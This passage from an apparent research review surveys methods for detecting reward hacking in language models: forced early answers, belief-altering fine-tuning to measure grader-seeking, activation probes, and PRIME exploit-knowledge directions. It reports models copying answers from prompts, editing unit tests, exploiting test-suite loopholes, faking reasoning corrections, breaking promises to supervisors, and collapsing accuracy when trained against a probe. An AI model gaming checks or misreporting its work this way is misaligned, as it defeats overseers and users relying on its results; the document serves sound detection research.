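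One problem was to count the irregular triangles that can be formed from the corners of a cube, and the prompt gave away the answer, 24. In its reasoning, the hacking model calculated 16 − 36 = −20, called this clearly incorrect, and then "re-evaluated" to get 24. But the model already answered 24 when the program cut the reasoning after 10%, before any of this arithmetic, which suggests that the apparent correction was not an honest one.

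### Continuation value and forced-answer value

An ordinary critic estimates V(s), the *continuation value*, which assumes that the policy carries on normally from the prefix s. TRACE measures a *forced-answer value*. If e is the text that ends the reasoning and opens the answer, and R̃ is the proxy reward, then

$$F^{\pi}_{\tilde R}(s)=V^{\pi}_{\tilde R}(s\cdot e)$$

The forced-answer value is therefore an action value, if we treat the whole of e as one action. It is the reward the policy would get, on average, if it stopped reasoning now. The difference V(s) − F(s) is the policy's average gain from continuing to reason.

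Suppose an honest solver and a hacker both earn the reward on 95% of attempts. A good proxy critic predicts 0.95 for both at the prompt, and its average prediction over each model's own responses stays at 0.95 at every later point in the reasoning. We then force each model to answer after 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of its reasoning. The honest solver might average a reward of 0.1 at each of the first seven points, then 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95, for an overall average of about 0.31. If the hacker can copy the answer from the prompt, it averages 0.95 at every point. After 10% of the reasoning, finishing it would raise the honest solver's average reward by 0.85 and leave the hacker's unchanged.

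The continuation value can't distinguish the hacking model from an honest solver because it includes all the work the honest solver has yet to do. In the experiment, a proxy critic would at least have given higher values to the hacking model, which succeeded about 75% of the time, than to the comparison model, which succeeded about 28% of the time. But a more skilled honest model could also succeed 75% of the time.

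An investigator could fit a post-hoc critic to the forced-answer value by adding e to many prefixes, sampling the frozen policy's answers, and using their rewards as labels. Once trained, the critic would reduce the need for sampling. Training the critic only on ordinary responses would not be enough, because the policy rarely stops after a tenth of its reasoning.

### How well TRACE detected the hacks

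The team tested TRACE on answers that had earned the full reward, which were either hacks from the hacking models or honest solutions from the comparison models. TRACE flags an answer as a hack if its score exceeds a cutoff. The team set this cutoff to the average TRACE score of the initial policy, the same model before reinforcement learning, assuming that it did not yet hack.

They compared TRACE with a text monitor, a language model that reads the problem and the response and judges whether the response really solves it. The monitor was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct for mathematics and the 32-billion-parameter version for code. The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged answers that are hacks) with recall (the share of hacks that the detector flags). A perfect detector scores 1.

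| Loophole | Model trained | Text monitor | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, answer in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.755 | 0.964 |
| | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.660 | 0.932 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.595 | 0.898 |
| | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.517 | 0.883 |
| Mathematics, negative numbers accepted | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.830 | 0.956 |
| | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.528 | 0.927 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.558 | 0.878 |
| | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.394 | 0.875 |
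| Code, solution in the prompt | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.159 | 0.654 |
| | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.050 | 0.587 |
| Code, "else" accepted | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.457 | 0.593 |

TRACE did better than the monitor in every case, but F1 scores are hard to judge without knowing how common the hacks were. If half the answers were hacks, a detector that flagged everything would score 0.67, which is more than TRACE scored on code. For one row, the share of hacks can be roughly estimated from the success rates of the two 3B mathematics models. If the team kept every successful answer from both, about 73% were hacks, and flagging everything would score about 0.84. TRACE's 0.932 is still clearly better, but by a smaller margin than its lead over the monitor.

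The monitors did worse on the larger Qwen mathematics models, whose reasoning was more convincing. Newer monitors may do better. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), GPT-5.2 detected 45% of the hacks when it judged coding sessions one at a time, and 63% when it could compare several. That benchmark, also named TRACE, covers 54 types of hack and doesn't focus on hidden ones, so its results are not directly comparable.

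TRACE also worked when only part of the training data contained a loophole. When about a quarter of the mathematics problems contained hints, or a flawed checker graded half of them, its F1 score rose above 0.8 soon after hacking began. By contrast, the length of the chain of thought changed in similar ways in hacking and comparison models.

An investigator who doesn't know what the proxy is could also use TRACE scores to look for it. Wang and colleagues sorted answers into two groups by score and asked a language model how the groups differed. The model correctly identified the answers disguised as problem numbers, which it failed to do when a text monitor had sorted the answers. But the prompt mentioned that hacking cases typically had hints at the beginning of the question, which is much of the solution, so a loophole nobody suspects would be harder to find.

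### When effort is a poor guide

TRACE will probably miss hacks that take a lot of work. A coding agent might spend most of its session searching for the hidden tests, and if TRACE cut the session short before the agent found them, the agent would have nothing to copy. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes another possible case, in which models answering science questions guess an answer and then verify it instead of deriving it. If a model has to test many guesses before one fits, early forced answers will usually be wrong, and its curve will look like that of a model that isn't hacking.

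Wang and colleagues slightly varied the effort the hack required by writing some hints as short calculations, such as 3 × 3 + 3 for 12. Models took longer to learn the hack when the calculation had more steps, but a 7B model eventually earned a reward close to 1 in every version. A large text monitor also detected the use of these harder hints more easily, because the model had to write out the calculation. A monitor can therefore cover some of the cases that TRACE misses, as long as the model writes its work down honestly. For more complex hacks, the team suggests asking the model to finish its reasoning quickly instead of cutting it off.

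Easy tasks cause the opposite error. If a model knows the answer to a simple sum before it starts reasoning, its forced answers are correct from the first cut and its TRACE score is high, although it used no loophole. Questions with few possible answers can also raise the score, since guessing among four options earns 0.25 on average with no reasoning. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to reason at length about problems it could answer at once. The team suggests measuring this by comparing the trained model with the initial one on clean problems.

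The initial policy is also a poor baseline if it already copied hints before training, because its own TRACE score will be high and the cutoff will let more hacks through. A method based on reasoning has nothing to measure when a model skips the reasoning, as the 1.5B coding model did once it learned to exploit the "else" loophole. Wang and colleagues expect that if developers penalized high TRACE scores during training, the model would learn to hack only after a full chain of thought.

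### Replacing the reward with the model's own answer

TRACE needs a proxy reward to score the forced answers. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, instead checked whether each forced answer matches the model's final answer. In effect, they measure a forced-answer value under a reward that equals 1 when the two answers match, whether or not the final answer is correct.

One experiment tested a compressed version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, small enough to run on a laptop, on 50 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model received each problem twice, once as written and once with an added line that revealed the answer. Its reasoning was cut every 30 tokens, and at each cut the model was made to answer five times. The experiment recorded the first cut where at least four of the five answers matched the model's final answer.

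The median response committed to an answer after 73% of its reasoning without a hint and after 3% with one. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.878. This is the probability that a random unhinted response commits later than a random hinted one, counting ties as half. The AUROC was higher, at 0.931, for the 40 problems that the model answered correctly both with and without the hint, so the measure was not just detecting wrong answers. In the four cases where the model answered incorrectly despite the hint, it usually committed late, much as it did without hints.

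This small experiment used one model, which had not been trained to exploit a flawed reward. The hint was still in the prompt when the program forced an early answer, so the model's ability to repeat it is unsurprising. The experiment shows that an available answer leaves a measurable sign even without a verifier. It is weaker evidence about goals, because a model that knows the answer will also commit early. Because the measurement doesn't use the reward, it also can't show which reward the model might be pursuing. Shen and colleagues therefore treat early commitment as a reason to look more closely, not as proof of hacking.

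### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Changing language models' beliefs provides some of the most direct evidence of what they pursue. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's output, whether in training, evaluation or ordinary use.

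A simple way to test whether a model favors the grader over the user is to put the grader's preference in the prompt. In one test, a user asked for an odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training answered 4. But models can recognize such prompts as tests. GPT-5.5 treated one conflict between a grader and a user as a test and wrote the code the user would prefer, though it might not have done so otherwise.

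The team therefore changed beliefs through training. *Synthetic document fine-tuning* trains a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks that treat some claim as true. Here the claims concerned harmless points of Python style, such as whether to build a list with a comprehension (a compact expression) or an explicit loop. The documents described what graders and other parties prefer, but never showed models acting on those preferences, because a model could then have imitated the examples.

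Changing one belief at a time did not work, because a model could infer other beliefs from the new one. A model taught that its grader preferred comprehensions might conclude that users wanted them too and write them to please users. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership reasoned that the leadership must endorse a preference the documents had attributed to EU law.

The solution was to set two parties against each other. The team fine-tuned one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy on documents in which the preferences are reversed. The *grader gap* is the difference in how often the two copies use comprehensions:

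$$\text{grader gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

Here R is the rate of feature f (comprehensions), G is the grader and D is the opposing party. The subscripts show which feature each party prefers, and ¬f is the alternative. If the copies use comprehensions in 90% and 20% of programs, the gap is 70 percentage points. A model that follows users instead of the grader would have a negative gap, and one that writes comprehensions purely from habit would have a gap of zero.

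The opposing party could be users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented EU regulation. The team also tested quotation marks and error handling. They used log-odds instead of percentages for many comparisons, because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move. A rise from 95% to 99% is 4 percentage points, but in log-odds it is about four times as large as a rise from 50% to 60%.

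### Checks on models with known dispositions

To test whether the grader gap measures what it should, the team built three models with known preferences from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They put the original model in workspaces where documents contained conflicting wishes from users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership, and instructed it to serve one of them. They kept the sessions in which its final action matched that party's wishes, removed mentions of the instruction from the reasoning, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on these edited sessions.

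On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified all three preferences. The model trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points when the documents set the grader against users. The results were weaker for the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three other sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues point out that this model had learned its preference least well and that gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader. That may explain the weaker results, but an investigator with an unfamiliar model could not so easily tell a failed measurement from a weak preference.

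A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to hack. Their reward depended on passing unit tests, and both had learned to edit the test files. On the comprehensions test, the average grader gap for gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the hacking version. For Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. Redwood had separately judged that Kimi had learned the hacking less strongly.

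The synthetic documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest that training on one kind of hack made the models more responsive to graders in general. A gap above zero is hard to interpret by itself, because one party's documents may be more convincing. Even the original gpt-oss-120b had a gap of 33 points. Comparing models given the same documents is safer, because differences between the documents can't by themselves explain why the gap grew.

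### The trend during o3's training

The team then measured the gap at four checkpoints of a reinforcement learning run for o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three style features and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

On average, the grader gap rose between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader, while the gaps between other parties changed much less. The rise was clear on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on two of the other sets, including one of realistic programming exercises.

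In another experiment, the documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty, or the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a tool it needed to finish the task. The latest checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the earliest checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

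Part of the rise in the average gap may have come from the later checkpoint recalling the documents better. In the longest fifth of its responses on ten sets of tasks, it mentioned the documents' content about 11% of the time, compared with 1% for the earliest checkpoint. The gap still rose when the team kept only responses that recalled the preferences correctly, but very few responses from the earliest checkpoint remained. It also rose among responses of similar length. Better recall is therefore unlikely to explain the whole trend, though the evidence comes from a single training run.

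### Changing the policy's beliefs and changing the critic's labels

The grader gap has a simple relation to critics. Let π₁ and π₂ be the two fine-tuned copies, and let the reward f be 1 if a program uses comprehensions and 0 otherwise. Averaged over the same prompts, the grader gap is

$$V^{\pi_1}_{f}-V^{\pi_2}_{f}$$

Højmark and colleagues keep the measurement fixed and change what the policy believes about its grader. If the policy uses that belief to decide what to write, its answers should change. The proposed diagnosis instead compares the values of one policy under two rewards, so it changes only the labels on answers the policy has already written.

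Suppose two coding models write identical, correct programs and have identical critics, but one writes them to give users what they want and the other because it expects the grader to reward them. Fine-tuning both models on documents in which the grader rewards double quotes and users want single quotes creates a conflict between the two goals that was absent from the original data. The models should then choose different quotes.

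A weakness of this direct test is that fine-tuning creates new models, while the conclusion is supposed to be about the original. The team has some evidence that the side effects were small, but they did not compare the models broadly on unrelated tasks. A gap near zero is also ambiguous. The team had to revise the documents and training method many times to get reliable results, so a model that seems indifferent to its grader may not have absorbed the belief or may not recall it during the task. A more capable model might even recognize that someone had altered its beliefs. A critic fitted after training avoids these problems because it doesn't change the policy.

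Reward-seeking is also only one way to pursue a proxy. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, stresses that reward hacking does not imply reward-seeking. A model might have learned to skip difficult tests as a narrow habit, without any idea of a grader. It would earn undeserved reward, and two critics could reveal where, but changing its beliefs about the grader might not change its behavior. The method also doesn't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

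### A test bed for post-hoc critics

These experiments provide language models whose dispositions are known in advance, which is what a test of post-hoc critics needs most. An investigator could freeze several of these models, fit critics to them without knowing which was which, and then check whether the critics' predictions correctly sort the models by disposition.

The workspaces from the gpt-oss-120b experiments already contain both the grader's stated wishes and the user's, so the investigator could score each final action against each of them and fit one critic to each score. Varying the share of workspaces in which the grader and user disagree would show how many such cases the critics need, as in the maze test proposed for game-playing agents. The grader gap would give a separate ranking of the same models, based on different tasks.

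The test should include a model that acts out of habit but looks like it is trying to please the grader. For example, if the grader wanted comprehensions in every workspace, a model that always writes comprehensions would get the same proxy scores as one that follows the grader's wishes. The critics should fail to separate these two models until the grader's wishes vary, but the grader gap should separate them if the models adopt the new beliefs.

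The mathematics models from the TRACE experiments would suit a different test. On problems with a correct hint, a critic fitted to the training reward and one fitted to the answer key should agree, for both the hacking and the comparison models. On problems with a wrong hint, the investigator could use agreement with the hint as the proxy and the correct answer as the intended goal. The critic fitted to the intended goal should predict an average of about 0.01 for the 3B hacking model and about 0.27 for the comparison model. Adding forced-answer critics would show whether they can reveal that the model copies hints, using only problems with correct hints.

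The choice of labels and comparisons would affect the result. A model that tries to edit the tests and fails gets no proxy reward, and a label based only on success would not distinguish the attempt from an honest failure. Some problems also invite more hacking than others, so a critic might seem to detect hacks when it has only learned to recognize those problems. *HackTrace* (2026), a study of detectors for reward hacking in code, measures how well each detector separates answers to the same problem and its accuracy over all problems together. Its best detector scored above 0.99 on both. A test of critics should also include both measures.

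Good results on such models might not carry over to ordinary ones. Højmark and colleagues made their three models with fairly little fine-tuning, which they suspect taught surface patterns more than deep preferences. The Redwood models are closer to the practical case, because they learned to exploit a flawed reward during reinforcement learning. The investigator could use the tests these models can edit as the proxy signal, and a protected copy of those tests with extra cases as the intended signal.

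## Predictions of reward read from a model's own activations and answers

A critic with its own network takes only text as input and shares no calculations with the policy. An investigator who wants evidence from inside the policy can instead fit a *probe*, a small predictor that takes the policy's *activations* as input. Activations are the numbers that each layer of the policy's network computes while processing the text.

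When the policy is frozen, the prefix completely determines its activations. A text critic with unlimited data and a large enough network could therefore learn to reproduce the policy's calculations and predict at least as well as any probe. With less data, a probe may predict better, and it takes much less compute to train because the policy has already done most of the computation. Unlike a text critic, a good probe also provides evidence that the policy has computed something related to its future reward.

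A probe may be able to predict reward from a policy's activations even if the policy makes no use of that information. Similarly, if the activations encode a style of writing, a probe could predict the number of commas from them even if the policy never uses that number. To learn whether information affects behavior, the investigator has to change the activations and see how the answers change.

### Value neurons

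Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, searched for estimates of success in the activations of several language models. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Their probe, a network with one hidden layer, read the activations of a single layer of the model and predicted this reward at every token. They trained it by *temporal-difference learning*, which pushes each prediction towards the next one and only the last prediction towards the actual reward. The mismatch at each earlier step is

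$$\delta_t=\gamma V(s_t)-V(s_{t-1})$$

After training the probe, Xu and colleagues removed the inputs with the smallest weights. The probe's predictions barely worsened even when only about 1% of the inputs remained. The team calls the remaining inputs *value neurons*, where a neuron is one number in a layer's activations.

Before the models began to answer, these neurons predicted success only modestly, with an average AUROC of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks, where chance is 0.5. Question length alone gave 0.62, and for the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, it predicted success better than the value neurons did on both benchmarks. Some of the early signal may therefore reflect how hard a question looks. On another set of mathematics problems, the neurons' AUROC at the end of the response mostly stayed above 0.8.

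Xu and colleagues also looked for neurons that track prediction errors. They divided each response into paragraphs and estimated the value at each break by sampling completions. The change in value between breaks measures how much a paragraph helped or hurt. They trained a new probe to predict these changes and again pruned its inputs to a small set of neurons. They named these *dopamine neurons*, after brain cells whose firing tracks unexpected reward. In their examples, one such neuron peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when its logic failed.

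The general relation is weaker than those examples suggest. Even though the team kept only paragraphs that changed the value by more than 0.3, the correlation between predicted and measured changes averaged only 0.28 across layers for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Predictions from the best layers were more useful. With these used to choose among four candidate continuations at each paragraph, accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 averaged 72.3% over three models, compared with 66.1% for random choices.

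To test whether value neurons affect behavior, the team set 1% of the neurons in one layer to zero. The 7B model's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing random neurons left it at 74.6% on average, and zeroing neurons chosen by a probe for next-token prediction also did no harm. Zeroing value neurons mostly damaged reasoning. In layer 2, it cut accuracy on school mathematics problems from 93.0% to 52.8%, while scores on two tests of factual recall changed by less than 4 points.

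These neurons matter for solving problems, but perhaps not because they represent reward. A long derivation can fail at any step, so general damage would hurt it more than it would hurt the recall of one fact. A fall to 1.2% accuracy looks more like general damage than the loss of a reward estimate. In layer 3, a pruning method that ignores reward also reduced accuracy, to 48.2%. Xu and colleagues call the interventions preliminary and warn that the selected neurons may overlap with ones that have unusually large activations, and that a probe trained on different answers might select others. A more informative experiment would set the neurons to the activation levels typical when failure is likely and check whether the model tries another approach.

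Value neurons appeared in Qwen, Llama and Phi models of up to 14 billion parameters, and on coding and instruction-following tasks as well as mathematics. Their positions overlapped across datasets far more than expected by chance. The overlap figures also imply that about 44% of the top 1% of neurons in the base model Qwen-2.5-7B were in the top 1% of a version trained by reinforcement learning, against 1% expected by chance. The base model had these neurons before any reinforcement learning, so an internal estimate of success is not by itself a sign that training gave a model the goal of earning reward.

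### A probe in place of a critic

A probe of this kind can also be used during training. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes POISE, a method in which the policy writes two answers to each prompt. A linear regression then predicts the prompt's expected reward from activations at the end of the prompt and the end of the reasoning, and from the policy's uncertainty about its tokens. The training algorithm subtracts this prediction from the reward as a baseline and keeps updating the regression as the policy changes.

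A baseline that depends on the answer being scored would bias the update, so POISE computes each answer's baseline from the activations of the other answer. With this method, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 50.1% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7% when each answer's baseline came from its own activations and 49.3% for PPO with a separate critic as large as the policy.

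Choi and colleagues also compared the probe with separate critics on mathematics, coding, tool use and instruction following, using policies as large as GPT-OSS-120B. The probe was competitive throughout and often more accurate, but the comparison somewhat favored it because it used activations from a complete sampled answer, which the critics were not given.

This low cost would help an investigator with a frozen policy. One pass over a set of scored answers supplies all the activations, and the investigator can then fit one probe to the proxy reward and another to the intended-goal signal. If both are linear regressions with the same inputs and the same penalty κ on large weights, their difference is exactly the probe that would result from fitting to the difference in rewards:

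$$(X^\top X+\kappa I)^{-1}X^\top\tilde r-(X^\top X+\kappa I)^{-1}X^\top r^*=(X^\top X+\kappa I)^{-1}X^\top(\tilde r-r^*)$$

Here X holds the activations, and r̃ and r* list the two scores for each answer. When the two critics are trained separately, the match is only approximate.

If the resulting probe predicted the difference well, the policy's activations would distinguish answers that satisfy both signals from answers that satisfy only the proxy. The policy might represent that distinction, or its activations might encode a feature that correlates with it, such as the word "else" in the programs that fooled the flawed checker in the TRACE experiments. Choi and colleagues did not face this question, because each of their tasks had only one reward. Their probe also predicts one value for the whole prompt, so it could not show where in an answer the two signals diverge.

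### Training against a probe

POISE uses its probe only as a baseline, so the policy cannot earn more reward by changing what the probe reads. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student report for a Stanford course, shows what can happen without that protection. Yeung and Ramaswamy trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model with RLOO for 100 steps on Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. A program checked the answers. They then fitted a linear probe to the model's activations at the end of the reasoning, and it separated correct from incorrect attempts with an AUROC of 0.98.

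The probe was very useful as long as nobody trained on its output. Choosing the attempt it scored highest out of 16 raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction during generation affected accuracy no more than pushing them in random directions. The activations therefore contained information about which answers were correct, but this experiment gave no evidence that the model used it along that direction.

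The students then replaced the checker with the probe and trained for another 100 steps. The probe's average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while accuracy during training fell from 57% to 32%. In a later evaluation that counted only the first answer in each response, accuracy fell by 31 percentage points. A run that started from the model before its original reinforcement learning also failed, with first-answer accuracy falling from 29% to 7%.

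The model trained against the probe learned to write in a particular style. All its responses used at least three of seven stock features, such as numbered steps or the phrase "step by step", compared with 15% of responses from the model trained with the checker. In the checker-trained model, these features had a correlation of 0.32 with correct answers, but after training against the probe the correlation was close to zero. The probe's original AUROC of 0.98 did not show that it relied partly on style. Similarly, a CoinRun critic could do well in training by looking for the wall.

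Yeung and Ramaswamy also report that the probe's direction began to affect accuracy after the model had trained against it, but the evidence is thin. At one of three strengths, pushing along the direction gave accuracy 8.3 points higher than a random push, a difference of less than 1.5 standard errors with about 100 partial answers per condition. The collapse in accuracy is much clearer, although it comes from one small model and one task.

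When the students multiplied the probe's score by the checker's, the collapse did not occur, because a wrong answer could then earn at most 0.1. They also argued, but did not test, that a probe would be safe as a baseline, which is close to what POISE does. The policy is also not optimized against a probe fitted after training. That would change if developers saw a large difference between a proxy probe and an intended probe and penalized that difference in further training. The policy could then reduce the difference by changing its style while continuing to exploit the tests.

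### Separating correctness from acceptance

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) measured a model's judgments of whether a program was correct separately from its predictions of whether a flawed grader would accept it. They use the name PRIME for the combined ability to judge whether a program solves its task, predict whether the grader will accept it, and explain how a program could pass without solving the task.

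Their main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct. They trained it on about 3,200 programming problems with GRPO, which does not use a critic. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete suite with three loopholes. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, end the test process early with an exit command, or add a configuration file that interferes with the testing software. The model saw only the problem statement. They also scored the same programs with a complete "gold" suite but did not use those scores in training.

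The two scores sort programs into four classes:

| Class | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| Robust-honest | At least 0.8 | At least 0.8 |
| Narrow-honest | At least 0.8 | Between 0.1 and 0.8 |
| Hack | At least 0.8 | Below 0.1 |
| Ordinary failure | Below 0.8 | Any |

Despite their names, these classes depend only on scores, so a sincere attempt that handled little beyond the proxy tests would count as a hack.

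During training, the proxy pass rate rose to 0.86, while the gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. Robust-honest programs were the most common at first, narrow-honest ones became more common in the middle, and by the end about 65% of programs were hacks.

### What two critics would add

If we treat these pass rates as mean rewards, a proxy critic and an intended critic of the final model would differ by about 0.74 on average at the prompt. Scoring the programs already gives this number. Each hack contributes more than 0.7 to the difference, so hacks must account for at least 0.45 of the 0.74.

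The average hack rate doesn't show whether the model hacks on about two-thirds of its attempts at every problem or on every attempt at two-thirds of the problems. Critics could tell these cases apart, but so could an investigator who sampled each problem several times, since the gold suite can score any program easily in this experiment. If the model hacks on only some attempts at each problem, critics could also find the point within an answer where a hack becomes likely, which is a better reason to fit them here.

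The two values would still not identify the class of solution. Suppose one policy always writes programs that score 1 on the proxy tests and 0.5 on the gold tests. Another writes perfect programs half the time, and the other half it writes hacks that score 1 on the proxy tests and 0 on the gold tests. Both policies have a proxy value of 1 and a gold value of 0.5. An investigator who wants to predict hacks should therefore fit a critic to the hack label.

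The critics also would not show whether the model knew that its program was wrong. Beigi and colleagues describe a sorting problem on which two checkpoints submitted the same exploit, an object that compares as equal to anything. In its reasoning at step 40, the model treated the object as a valid solution. At step 140, it acknowledged that the program did not sort anything but predicted that the tests would accept it. Both submissions receive the same score, so the critics would get the same label for each. On a fixed set of hacks, the share that the model defended as correct fell from 82% at step 40 to 14% at step 200, while the share it recognized as incorrect rose from 11% to 74%.

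### Judging reasoning, answers and activations

The team measured PRIME from the model's reasoning, its answers to direct questions and its activations. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the reasoning the model wrote during training and rated the evidence for each part of PRIME from 0 to 5.

For the direct questions, the team showed each checkpoint a problem and a finished program. They asked whether the program was correct, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and whether some concrete mechanism could let it pass despite failing the task. The same judges rated the answers. Every checkpoint saw the same programs, so changes in the ratings came from the model, not from the programs it was writing at the time.

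For the activations, the team used the same questions and recorded the model's state just before it began to answer. At step 200, they took the average activations for questions whose answers scored 4 or 5 and subtracted the average for those that scored 0 or 1:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{high}}-\bar h_{\text{low}}$$

This gives one direction v for each part of PRIME at each layer. A checkpoint's score is the projection of its activations h onto that direction, v·h/‖v‖. On held-out examples, the directions predicted high ratings with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, while directions built from shuffled labels performed near chance.

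After the team reduced the audited ratings to high or low, the two judges agreed on 94% of them, and human reviewers agreed with the judges on 92%. High agreement doesn't show that the ratings measure the right thing. The rubric gives credit for a clear, specific assessment of correctness even if the assessment is wrong, and the judges don't see test results. A checkpoint that confidently defended a hack as a correct solution could therefore get full marks for judging correctness.

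The questions also supply part of the answer, because they mention a limited evaluator and a program that passes while failing its task. A model might recognize a loophole when asked about one without having considered it while writing code. The ratings therefore measure the judgments a model makes when asked these questions. The activation scores have the same limitation, since their directions come from those ratings.

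This measurement would be more comparable with a pair of critics if the model estimated two probabilities, one for a given program passing each suite. The investigator could then check the estimates against the actual results. Accurate estimates for both suites would show that the model can tell acceptance from correctness, and no judge would have to rate how clearly it explains the difference.

### The order in which the scores rose

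The team counted hacking as sustained once the hack rate reached 25% in two consecutive evaluations. All three parts of PRIME crossed their thresholds before that, and the activation scores rose slightly before the answers did.

| | Step, from activations | Step, from answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting the proxy's verdict | 43 | 47 |
| Explaining an exploit | 96 | 103 |

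Beigi and colleagues conclude that the model learned to assess programs, then to predict the grader, and then to reason about exploits, all before sustained hacking began at about step 164. But the model hacked occasionally before then. The sorting exploit had appeared by step 40, long before the scores for explaining exploits crossed their threshold, so practice with an exploit may have taught the model to describe it. The rubric could also have influenced the order, because giving a clear verdict on a program is easier than describing a working exploit in detail.

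Nearly a third of the exploit knowledge elicited by direct questions was missing from the chain of thought. Some of this could be concealment, but the questions were leading and would produce a similar result with a model that had nothing to conceal.

### Forecasts of later hacking

The team predicted hacking with a score, Φ, the share of a fixed set of hacks for which a checkpoint's answers rated at least 4 on all three parts of PRIME. Φ reached 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began.

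They also examined 200 checkpoints from before that point. Among those that hacked less than 5% of the time, checkpoints with low Φ hacked 5% of the time after 20 more steps, while those with high Φ hacked 37% of the time. Checkpoints with low Φ that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time reached only 25%.

Post-hoc critics could not have made this forecast, because for a checkpoint that rarely hacks they would show little difference due to hacking, whatever the model was about to learn. But Φ may have succeeded partly because, among checkpoints that rarely hacked, those with high Φ were further along in training. The comparison held the current hack rate constant but not the training step, and both Φ and hacking rose during training.

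The same problem affects the broader claim that Φ predicts misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding. Across checkpoints, Φ accounted for 77% of the variation in how often the model gave such answers, and it rose about 45 steps before they did. Beigi and colleagues take this earlier rise as evidence of more than a shared trend. But many things change over a training run, and one that changes early will seem to predict others that change later.

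Comparisons between models suggest a looser connection between knowledge of the loopholes, as measured by Φ, and how often a model used them. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model finished training with a Φ of 0.10 and a hack rate of 8%, while the 14B model reached 0.78 and 65%. But Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest Φ in these comparisons, 0.82, and a hack rate of only 48%.

### Changing the reward partway through training

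At step 180, when the hack rate was about 40%, the team made copies of the model and continued training them with different rewards, without notifying them of the change. In three of the copies, the team closed two of the three loopholes, and hacking shifted to the remaining one, which accounted for 85% to 91% of each copy's hacks after 60 steps. Ratings for explaining that loophole rose 12 to 17 steps before its use did, so the model was adapting to the current reward and not just repeating one memorized hack.

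The team trained another copy on the gold score. Its hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but Φ stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps, the team restored the flawed reward, and the hack rate climbed back to 25% in 22 steps. The original model had needed 164 steps to reach that rate.

This copy shows why a high Φ is poor evidence that a model pursues the proxy. While it trained on the gold score, it could still explain the exploits but hardly ever used them. A conscientious programmer who knows the weaknesses of testing software would also get a high Φ. Two critics fitted to the copy at that stage would correctly show few hacks, but would not show how quickly hacking could return. The retained knowledge probably helped hacking return, but the experiment can't isolate its effect because the copy's weights were also still close to those of a model that hacked.

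With random rewards, by contrast, Φ fell from 0.74 to about 0.15 within 70 steps, and hack rates stayed between 4% and 7%. Beigi and colleagues infer that the ability persists only under a consistent reward. Training on noise may have weakened other abilities too, so measuring performance on unrelated tasks would help to interpret this result.

### Removing the directions

Because the reward switches changed the whole model, the team tested the activations more directly by removing the three PRIME directions while the model was writing programs. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, more than when they removed random directions or directions built from shuffled labels. Removing the PRIME directions hardly changed coding accuracy in a test with no evaluator (0.61 to 0.59), whereas removing a direction associated with successful coding reduced it to 0.44. Adding the PRIME directions increased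 hacking.

This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because changing the activations changed the behavior, but what the directions do is still unclear. Removing them also made narrow-honest programs less common and ordinary failures more common, so the model lost some proxy reward it had earned without hacking. Beigi and colleagues therefore conclude that the directions contribute to behavior that depends on the evaluator, and they do not present removing them as a remedy without side effects.

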